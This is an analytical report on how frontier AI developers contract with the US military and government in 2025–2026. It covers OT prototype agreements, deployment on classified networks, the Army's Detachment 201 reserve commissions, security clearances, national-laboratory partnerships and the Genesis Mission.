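- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

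A frontier developer with little defense business easily meets the first condition. An established weapons manufacturer can meet it by bringing in such a developer as a significant partner.

For OT agreements, the Pentagon must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and federal procurement ethics rules also apply. If officials expect a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that an OT agreement is essential to the project's success. Until December 2024, the law required a more senior official to make this finding. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify Congress's defense committees 30 days in advance. The threshold applies to each transaction separately, so four agreements worth up to $200 million each did not require that notice, though together they could have cost $800 million.

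Section 4022 has no default rule on who owns the data, software or retrained models that a project produces, so the parties must negotiate this. For a frontier developer, ownership could matter more than the price. The agreement may determine whether the company can learn from military users' questions, and whether an agency can keep its adapted weights when the work ends. It can also let the government give the prototype to another contractor. The terms OpenAI has published cover how the Pentagon may use its models, but not who owns the results.

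California's SB 53 has an exception for conflicts with a federal "contract". A court would probably count an OT agreement as a contract, because it is a binding bargain and state law has no obvious reason to adopt a distinction from federal procurement. But a critic could argue that an OT agreement is by definition not a contract, so the legal form may affect whether the exception applies.

### Production without a new competition

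After a prototype project, the Pentagon can give the same company a follow-on production agreement without inviting rivals to bid. Section 4022 requires only that the Pentagon chose the original participants competitively and that they completed the prototype successfully. The Pentagon decides whether they did. The original solicitation need not have mentioned production.

For a production award above $100 million, a senior official must find that using the OT power is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must notify Congress, but only when making the award. The section doesn't cap the award's value. The four conditions for prototypes don't apply again, so a developer that qualified as a newcomer can still receive a production award after it has become a major defense supplier.

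This arrangement suits software particularly well because software doesn't have to be manufactured, and in 2024 Congress defined follow-on production to include sustaining a prototype or implementing its results "for continued or expanded use". A trial with a hundred analysts could become a service for the whole department. The weakness is that companies compete only at the start, when the sums are small and nobody knows which developer will have the best model two years later.

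### The 2025 awards

OpenAI received the first of the four agreements in June 2025. The War Department, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, lists it as a fixed-amount prototype agreement worth $200 million. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced all four agreements, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reported that all four were prototype OT agreements. The office wanted "agentic" tools, which can carry out tasks as well as generate text.

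A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under an agreement, an obligation is money it has legally committed, and spending is money it has paid out. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling (Breaking Defense, 2025). The total for the four companies would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option on every agreement, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted was not guaranteed.

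An agreement's ceiling can be a misleading guide to how much money is committed. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year prototype agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", worth at most $3.5 million. According to the contract-data site HigherGov, the command obligated the whole amount, so this agreement committed more money to OpenAI at signing than the $200 million award had. HigherGov also lists the $200 million award as openly competed, so OpenAI probably meets the competition requirement for follow-on production.

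The agreements cover much more than software licenses. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in tabletop exercises. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies".

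That last phrase matters most for civilian work because military priorities could, through such briefings, influence a developer's general research plans without anyone classifying a model or issuing an order. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the documents showed the companies were far more closely integrated into military AI development than outsiders had understood. The contracts support her claim that the relationship is close, but they do not show that any company changed its commercial model after a briefing.

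The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety specialist who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessments would serve the public better. She is right that a supplier should not be the only judge of its product. But developers know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, so the Pentagon would lose useful warnings if it relied only on independent assessments.

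The Pentagon later added work to these agreements, but the government redacted the descriptions of that work. The Intercept found that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed one expanded version on 6 February 2026. The amendment of 27 February covers classified networks. OpenAI thus moved from prototype to classified deployment by amending an existing agreement.

### Installing a model on a classified network

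A developer normally runs its model in data centers connected to the internet, where its staff can update the model at any time, study how people use it and block abusive accounts. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so somebody has to install a copy of the model on computers inside them. The Pentagon grades these networks by "impact level". Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for more sensitive networks.

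The Pentagon has to satisfy itself that a model's installation is secure before anyone can use it, which can take months even for unclassified work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. That was more than 14 months after OpenAI's first $200 million award. xAI's Grok joined the same day, and Google's Gemini was already there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

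The developer also needs a host inside the classified network. Anthropic got there early because Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations, built Claude into its own products. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI signed its classified agreement in February 2026, before its models were available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. OpenAI had just announced a partnership with Amazon that could change this. A developer can therefore sign an agreement before soldiers start using its model.

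Only people with security clearances can work on the installation. OpenAI said it would send cleared engineers to help the government and keep cleared safety researchers involved. Under the February amendment, the engineers can work in combatant commands, the military headquarters that direct operations around the world. Their work is military in a way that maintaining the commercial website is not, even if both jobs involve the same model.

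#### Loss of visibility

A developer's ordinary employees cannot see the prompts or outputs of a model on a classified network. This removes one of the main ways AI companies discover misuse. OpenAI says it can still check for prohibited uses itself because it runs and updates classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It also said it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms.

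OpenAI's arrangement is better than relying on a written promise, but outsiders can't judge how well it works because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

Even a good classifier may recognize a request to rank targets without revealing whether an officer followed the answer or what the bomb hit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. A company in that position cannot investigate its model's failures as it would after a civilian accident, let alone publish what it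 learned.

### Running, adapting and training a model in secret

An agency can run an unchanged copy of a commercial model on a classified network, or have the copy fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of specialized data. Fine-tuning on classified data would probably make the new weights classified too.

The Pentagon appears to want adapted models. The 2025 agreements call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the models on GenAI.mil as tuned for the government. But "tuned" could mean anything from new instructions and looser filters to retrained weights, and GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. These descriptions do not establish that a developer has trained a model on secret data.

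Training a frontier model from scratch on a classified network would be a much bigger step, because it would make the core of the developer's work classified. The published contract language does not describe such a run. It would also make little sense for most purposes, since the developer would have to assemble an enormous number of chips inside a secure facility and staff the run with cleared engineers, only to reproduce general abilities that its commercial model already has. The developer can add specialized knowledge far more cheaply by fine-tuning a copy of that model or letting it search classified files.

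As long as this holds, OT agreements will mostly give national-security status to copies of commercial models and to the people who maintain them. That could change if an agency wanted an ability that the developer was unwilling to put in any public model. An agency might also want to keep the existence of a new ability secret, and then even the original training run would need protection.

Because the Pentagon works from copies, each new commercial model has to go through installation and security checks again. The surrounding software can lag as well. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other programs, build agents or bring the AI into an email inbox. Yet the Pentagon had announced in May that its staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the same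 platform. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agents", and the official may have meant software that can work for long periods without help.

### Developers with classified access in late 2026

Anthropic had a long lead on classified networks. In March 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude on them through Palantir, and also to analyze imagery and other intelligence under the $200 million program. Google, OpenAI and xAI were in the same program but not yet on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft had put GPT-4 on its own top-secret cloud two years earlier, so the guide's claim is best read as covering only the Pentagon's program.

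The Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic insisted on limits that conflicted with its demand to use AI for "all lawful purposes". On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several are better known for supplying chips or cloud computing than for training frontier models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

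By September the military was using some of the replacements. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google employees protested in 2018, had moved months earlier. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. His comments are good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were in use, but his department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so they are weak evidence about which model is best.

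| Developer | Position on the Pentagon's classified networks | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement in February 2026; in use on Maven by September | Cloud only; OpenAI runs the filters; cleared staff take part |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Agreement in February 2026; in use on Maven by September | "Lawful operational use" |
| Google | Agreement in April 2026 | Access through a programming interface; no veto over lawful operational decisions |
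| Reflection | Among the eight companies announced in May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" |
| Anthropic | About 90 percent of the work moved to other models by September 2026 | Its proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon rejected |

The table leaves out the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, which OpenAI's agreement excludes.

### The case for speed

Michael's best argument for flexible agreements is that the leading developer keeps changing. He called the Pentagon's dependence on a single model a mistake, whichever company made it, because that company might have fallen behind. A purchase that took two years to arrange would deliver a model several generations old. With agreements already in place, the Pentagon could bring in OpenAI and xAI within weeks of its dispute with Anthropic and move most of its classified work within about half a year.

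OT agreements explain only part of that speed. They shorten negotiations but not security testing, which kept ChatGPT off the unclassified platform long after OpenAI had an agreement. The Pentagon also had prototype agreements with three other developers from July 2025, but it still depended on Anthropic because only Anthropic's model was running on its classified networks.

The Pentagon has published little evidence that faster adoption has improved its work. In its May announcement, it reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" on GenAI.mil in five months, or fewer than 80 prompts per user. It also said that some tasks now take days instead of months, but gave no data on the number of tasks or the quality of the results. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the department was treating the quantity of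 use as proof of success.

### Secrecy, audits and competition

Warren also complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She requested the full texts and asked whether every company had accepted the same terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

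The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of a model's tasks could reveal military plans, and a description of its filters could help someone defeat them. Those reasons are much weaker for the general limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI published some of its contract wording the day after signing, then published additions that the Pentagon later agreed to. If one company can disclose such terms safely, the others probably can too.

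Public information may also be getting scarcer. In November 2026 the office that made the 2025 awards took the name Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, and redesigned its website. Experts asked it to share more of the kind of information it used to supply, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, could provide a check that does not depend on publication. Section 4022 generally requires a prototype agreement with payments above $5 million to let the head of the GAO examine the participants' records. The requirement does not apply to a company that, in the previous year, made no other agreement allowing a government audit. If the company's only agreements in that year were cooperative agreements or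 OT agreements, the GAO can examine only the types of records those agreements opened to the government. The Pentagon can also waive the requirement if it explains its reasons to Congress and the GAO beforehand.

These exceptions make sense if the aim is to attract companies that would refuse to have their records audited. They also make the audit right weakest for newcomers to defense work, including several frontier developers in 2025. An audit of a company's records would also be more useful for tracing money than for checking whether its model gives reliable advice about targets.

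The evidence for the objection about competition is mixed. The Pentagon held an open competition before OpenAI's first award and doubled the number of companies in its announced group between July 2025 and May 2026, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. But it did not explain in the May announcement how it had chosen the new companies. Warren asked in particular about Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon may have had private evidence of what Reflection could do, but without published criteria, an excluded rival cannot tell whether its model was worse or whether it ever had a chance.

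In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill could give officials regular information about commercial models already in military use. But the secretary of defense would write the requirements, so the department that has withheld the contract terms would also decide much of what the companies had to report.

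## Reserve commissions and security clearances

Since June 2025, the Army has commissioned technology executives as part-time reserve officers who keep their civilian jobs. Security clearances affect more of a company's staff, because every engineer who works on a classified installation needs one. Commissions and clearances change what a person may do or disclose, but they don't change the legal status of the company's models.

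### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) presented their new unit as a way for technologists to serve without leaving their careers.

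The defense secretary's office had suggested the idea about 18 months earlier, and the Army volunteered to run a pilot. Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’* (2025) cites a Wired report that Sankar helped recruit the other three. The Army then opened a website where anyone could apply.

The Army appointed the four executives before it had decided what they would do. In late June, a spokesman could not name a project for them. Weeks later, an official told Defense One that "there isn't an answer yet" (*‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet*). The official said that once the officers had projects, they would individually work out how the Army would supervise them.

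The Army commissioned a second group on 10 June 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the group's members are Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara, managing director and chief technology officer of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook AI Research and former vice president at Reddit. By then the Army described Weil as OpenAI's former product chief.

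The officers sign eight-year contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. If all seven served only the minimum, the Army would get 784 hours a year, less than half of what one full-time employee works.

Recruiting below executive level could matter more to AI laboratories than recruiting executives. The Army is also commissioning people with three to five years of technical experience as lieutenants and captains, who can serve in operational units. The Navy wants software developers and early start-up employees for its own reserve innovation unit. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) describes the unit as a route into the Reserve for private-sector experts. An engineer who trains models during the week could spend some weekends working on related problems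 for the Navy.

### What a commission changes

Reserve officers are subject to military law only part of the time. Article 2 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers reservists during training, including weekend training and travel to and from it. It does not ordinarily cover them at their civilian jobs, but the military can order an officer back to active duty to face a court-martial for an offense committed on duty.

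How conflict-of-interest law applies to reserve officers also depends on the type of duty. The U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions* classes a reserve officer on active duty solely for training as a "special Government employee", a category for temporary and part-time officials. Some restrictions apply to these employees only in part, including the ban on taking pay to represent a private party before a federal agency. That ban would be awkward for a technology executive whose company sells to the government.

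| What the officer is doing | Military law | Conflict-of-interest category |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian job | Ordinarily no | Not a federal employee |
| Weekend training | Yes | Not expressly addressed in section 202 |
| Active duty solely for training | Yes | Special Government employee |
| Voluntary active duty lasting more than 130 days | Yes | Full government officer |
| Involuntary active duty | Yes | Special Government employee |

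The Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird* (1994) summarizes a federal appeals court ruling that a reserve officer who stayed on active duty beyond the 130-day limit was a regular officer, subject to the full ban unless an exception applied. Members of Detachment 201 are unlikely to come near the limit. Even one weekend a month and two weeks a year, the schedule the Army described in 2025, adds up to about 38 days.

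It is less clear whether the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes apply during weekend training. Under another section of the U.S. Code, a reservist who is not on active duty does not count as a federal employee, and section 202's express override of that rule covers only active duty. An officer's lawyer could therefore argue that the statutes do not apply on a training weekend.

The Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation covers part of this gap, since it applies whenever reservists perform official duties or use their military position. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 14-03* (2014), which is guidance without legal force, gives the example of an off-duty reserve commander who asks for donations on official stationery and is covered because she is using her rank. By the same reasoning, the regulation would cover an executive who pitched a product as "Lieutenant Colonel", but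 probably not one who attended the same meeting purely as a company representative.

A commission also exposes the officer to mobilization. Members of the detachment are Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists who can quickly expand the active Army in a war or other emergency. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, has called them "deployable assets". The Army has not announced any plan to deploy them, and calling up an executive would not give it control of the executive's company.

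Commissioned officers must still have a security clearance and a need to know before they can read classified files. But they can learn a good deal from unclassified work, including which problems worry the Army's leaders and what those leaders may want to buy.

### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The Army argues that it needs these people before a war starts. Its spokesman, Col. Dave Butler, told Breaking Defense that the country had often commissioned outside talent in wartime and was now doing it early "so that we can prepare and deter" (*Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*). Task & Purpose traced the idea to Ukraine, where soldiers who are engineers in civilian life improvise drones and print spare parts near the front.

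Companies could supply the same advice through civilian consultants. Miller's reasons for commissioning the executives instead, reported in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), were that they wanted to serve and that units respond differently to somebody in uniform. The second reason is plausible for an adviser who joins soldiers in the field, but weaker for one who advises generals on recruitment.

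The Army credits the first group with influencing its work on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Miller added that they had helped the Army place software developers in operational units and adapt ideas from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. The Army has given too little detail for outsiders to judge how much the officers contributed.

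Shannon French, a military ethicist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*, thinks hype from the AI companies is driving the program more than military need is. The Army's failure to assign any work in advance gives her view some support. However, the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) strongly supported bringing senior technologists into uniform, though nearly all of them criticized how the Army had launched the program.

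Critics worried mainly about the officers' financial interests. Sankar sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024, and the company had a $759 million Army contract for AI development. He promised to give away his reserve pay, roughly $10,000 a year, but that does not address his larger financial interest in Palantir. Bosworth's company, Meta, had partnered with Anduril to compete for an Army headset contract. Weil's company, OpenAI, received a $200 million Pentagon award within days of the commissioning ceremony, though no evidence has emerged that his commission influenced the award.

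On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. In its letter, which MeriTalk reported, the group compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". It feared that the officers might steer decisions in their companies' favor or share nonpublic information with them.

The Army now describes its safeguards much more specifically in public. In June 2025 it said that the officers would not make purchasing decisions and that its lawyers would decide what counted as a conflict, but it did not require the officers to withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. A year later a spokesman, Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests and that the law bars them from choosing vendors. They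 also file confidential financial disclosures, and lawyers review each task. When Howard spoke to Task & Purpose, the second group had no projects because the Army was still reviewing its members' disclosures.

The two accounts are compatible because the recusal covers the officers' work for the Army. Sankar can still help Palantir sell to the Pentagon as long as he has no part in the purchase as an officer. Miller said Sankar could not work on any AI program in uniform and had advised on talent management instead.

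The safeguards are good at keeping an officer out of a contract award but work less well for strategy. In *Letter from Senator Warren to Mike Obadal on ethics commitments*, Warren warned Obadal, an Anduril employee nominated to be the Army's second-ranking civilian, that recusal may miss work outside the narrow legal definition of a "particular matter". Her concern also applies to reserve officers. An officer could recommend that the Army rely more on autonomous drones without naming a supplier, and that advice could still enrich every company that makes their software.

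The first group's reported work falls close to that line. OpenAI's 2024 partnership with Anduril focused on counter-drone technology, which the Army listed among the areas the group had influenced. The Army has not said which officer advised on it, so the overlap does not show that anyone broke the rules. Outsiders cannot check because the disclosures are confidential, as they are for most part-time Pentagon advisers.

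Executives who recuse themselves also still know what the Army plans to buy. An officer could obey every disclosure rule and still guess better than a competitor which products to develop. The Army could reduce this advantage by publishing the officers' assignments and recruiting more people who have left the industry or sold their shares.

### Personal and facility clearances

A personal clearance is an official finding that someone can be trusted with classified information up to a certain level. A government agency or a company with classified work must sponsor the candidate for a job that requires access. The candidate answers a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. An official then decides whether to grant access and, under Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, must resolve any doubt in favor of national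 security.

The same order generally limits clearances to US citizens. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign national with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but a company could not staff a large research team this way.

Before seeing any classified information, the person signs a nondisclosure agreement. It remains binding after they change jobs or retire, unless the government releases them in writing. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit related writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement by letting the government collect a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

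The company needs a facility clearance before it can carry out classified contracts. It also needs a sponsor, either an agency or a cleared contractor. The company signs a security agreement with the government and appoints a security officer. That officer and the company's senior manager must obtain personal clearances, while directors who do not need access can formally exclude themselves from it. A company that wants to keep classified material on its premises also needs approved storage and computers.

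Officials then review foreign ownership, control or influence, asking whether a foreign investor, lender or customer could use its position to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work, even if it has never tried. For a small shareholder with no seat on the board, a board resolution denying it access may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government may require cleared Americans to exercise the owner's voting rights. A frontier developer that wanted both foreign capital and classified contracts might therefore have to accept limits on its investors' influence.

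A developer can avoid some of this by working through a contractor that already has clearance, as Anthropic did with Palantir. But the developer's own engineers still need personal clearances if they have to see secret data to fix a problem.

### Cleared and uncleared colleagues

OpenAI's classified agreement already separates its cleared engineers and safety researchers from colleagues who cannot see what military users ask the model. How much this affects the rest of the company's research can only be inferred.

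Suppose a cleared researcher finds that a model misreads one kind of intelligence report. The colleague best able to fix this may have no clearance. The researcher cannot show her the report, and even an exact description of the error might reveal what the agency was studying. He could try to reproduce the error with invented documents and give her those. If he failed, the error might remain in the commercial model even though someone at the company understood it.

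The barrier would be higher for foreign researchers, who generally cannot get a clearance however senior they are, while American colleagues can often wait for one. If classified projects became important to a laboratory, its foreign staff could lose influence over research they had started. Export rules on sharing technology with foreign staff could divide a laboratory in a similar way even when nothing is classified.

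Secrecy could also weaken internal dissent. Google's employees were able to protest Project Maven because they knew about it. Uncleared staff cannot object to a use they have never heard of, and cleared staff who object cannot give their colleagues the details. Cleared staff can still complain to an inspector general or congressional intelligence committees through legally protected channels, but they cannot use those channels to organize a petition inside the company.

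The size of these effects depends on how much of the work is secret. If a developer trains its models in the unclassified part of the company and sends only copies to classified networks, a fairly small group can handle the secret work. If the government wanted the main training run kept secret, the developer would have to clear many of its best researchers or reassign them, and most of the foreign citizens among them would have to leave the project.

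## National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

A developer with few cleared staff can work with people who already have clearances at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons, while most of the others do mainly open science. The department owns all 17 laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them, so a company usually signs an agreement with the contractor on terms the department has approved.

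### Laboratory agreements

In a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a company and a laboratory work on a research project together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and ideas but cannot give the company money. The company has to take part in the research, even if it pays for all of it. Under the model agreement in the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), each side may keep the inventions its own people make, and the company can negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. The government keeps a free, permanent license to use every invention from the project. If the company stops developing an invention but keeps the rights, the government can require it to license the invention to someone else.

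A company that only wants the laboratory's help can pay for it through a Strategic Partnership Project. A user agreement lets the company bring its own research to a laboratory's facilities, such as a supercomputer. *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016) includes a table comparing the terms for an American company spending private money.

| Agreement | Inventions | New data | Who pays |
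|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Each side may keep its own | Can stay confidential for up to five years | Shared, or the company pays |
| Strategic Partnership Project | Company may usually take ownership | Company can usually keep them confidential | Company pays the full cost |
| Proprietary user agreement | Company may keep its own | Company can keep them confidential | Company pays the full cost |
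| Non-proprietary user agreement | Each side may keep its own | Government has unlimited rights | Usually no charge for access |

If a company pays for a Strategic Partnership Project with federal grant money, the laboratory may own the inventions it makes and the government gets unlimited rights in the data.

Publication rules also differ. Users with free access are expected to publish, but paying users need not. In a CRADA, each side shows the other its draft papers and must consider written objections received within 30 days. The standard clause gives neither side a veto, but neither may reveal the other's trade secrets. The parties must also give the department a final report and a summary it can release.

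These terms predate frontier models and fit model weights badly. Weights that a company trained with its own money before the project can be protected as proprietary information. If the company and the laboratory then train them further together, the status of the new weights is unclear, because the model agreement's optional definition of software covers programs, source code and algorithms but does not mention weights. If the new weights count as software, the company has to deposit a copy with the department, and the government may run it. If they count as data, the company can keep them confidential for at most five years. That may be long enough commercially, because few models stay competitive for five years, but old weights could still reveal how the company trains its models. A careful developer would settle whether new weights count as software or data before work began.

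The developer should also assume that federal officials can see what it shares. The laboratory's contractor is not allowed to promise to withhold a partner's proprietary information from government employees. Those employees are bound by a criminal law on trade secrets instead of a nondisclosure agreement.

Classification depends on the information that goes into a project and comes out of it, not on signing one of these agreements. Laboratories mostly work for the government, so officials can often classify what the laboratories produce, and some nuclear results will be Restricted Data from the start. If a CRADA involves access to classified information, the company must disclose its foreign ownership and report later changes. The department also bars laboratories from using its fast-track approval, meant for routine projects, for any classified work.

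### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help install it. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia would share it. Los Alamos said in its own announcement that it would move Venado to a classified network.

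By August, the laboratory had made the move and Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model. The machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. In its first year, before the move, scientists used it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado's new tasks would include studying how plutonium ages and making sure guardrails against biological threats work. The head of the weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said the agency was using AI to analyze diagnostic data, design experiments and run its facilities better.

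Most of that describes what the laboratories planned to do with the machine. The announcement reported no findings made with o3, so it is good evidence that the model was installed but much weaker evidence that it helped. The laboratory did say that staff there and at other laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of scientific and national-security applications.

The arrangement is unusual for OpenAI because the model runs on Venado, a government computer, where it is harder for the company to control. Under OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon agreement, models run only on the company's own cloud. OpenAI has not published the Los Alamos terms, so outsiders cannot tell who controls the filters there or what the laboratory may do with the weights.

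None of this changed the status of o3 itself. OpenAI sold the same model to the public while weapons scientists used their copy on a classified network.

### What the Genesis Mission order requires

President Trump signed an executive order on 24 November 2025 that extended this kind of cooperation to the whole laboratory system. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to speed up science with AI. The secretary of energy runs it, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

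The order mainly directs the secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform", a shared system that would give researchers access to the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, scientific data, AI agents and, eventually, robotic laboratories. The secretary must also supply models trained for particular sciences. The administration wants to train models on the federal government's scientific datasets, which the order calls the world's largest collection.

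The security terms apply to everyone who uses the platform. The secretary must follow the existing rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, vet outside users, and set "uniform and stringent" procedures for their access to data and models. Outside partners must also comply with export controls. These provisions don't change the classification rules, so datasets remain as open or secret as they were before the order.

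For companies, the order relies mostly on existing laboratory agreements. It directs the secretary to standardize them and to write clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results. Those policies must cover discoveries from AI-directed experiments, which the older model agreement does not address. The secretary cannot use the order to compel a company to join, hand over weights or stop selling a model. The program also depends on Congress for funding.

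#### The companies

Twenty-four organizations had signed memoranda of understanding by 18 December 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025):

- AI developers and cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- makers of chips and computers: AMD, Cerebras, Dell, Groq, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia
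- others: Accenture, Armada, DrivenData, Palantir, Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI and XPRIZE

Meta was the most notable company not to sign. A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention to cooperate and leaves ownership, payment and secrecy to a later agreement. The list of signatories is a poor measure of how much work each company was doing, because some had active projects with the laboratories and others had only answered a request for ideas.

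The Department of Energy then set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, with an outside organization, TechWerx, as its administrator. In July 2026 its members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, which had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026). By late November the consortium had about 70 members and the promises had reached $2.5 billion. Much of this is in kind, so the total depends on how each company prices its own services.

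#### The deadlines

| Deadline | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges | 26 identified by early 2026 |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing | Internal task; publication not required |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose first datasets and models; plan how to add others securely | Internal task; publication not required |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories | Internal task; publication not required |
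| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge | Demonstrations in June and July |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president | Public fact sheet issued the same day |

The department almost certainly met the first deadline in substance. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that the program's director, Darío Gil, said early in the year that his teams were on track for the next ones. Gil was forecasting the progress of his own program, and the order did not require the department to publish the results.

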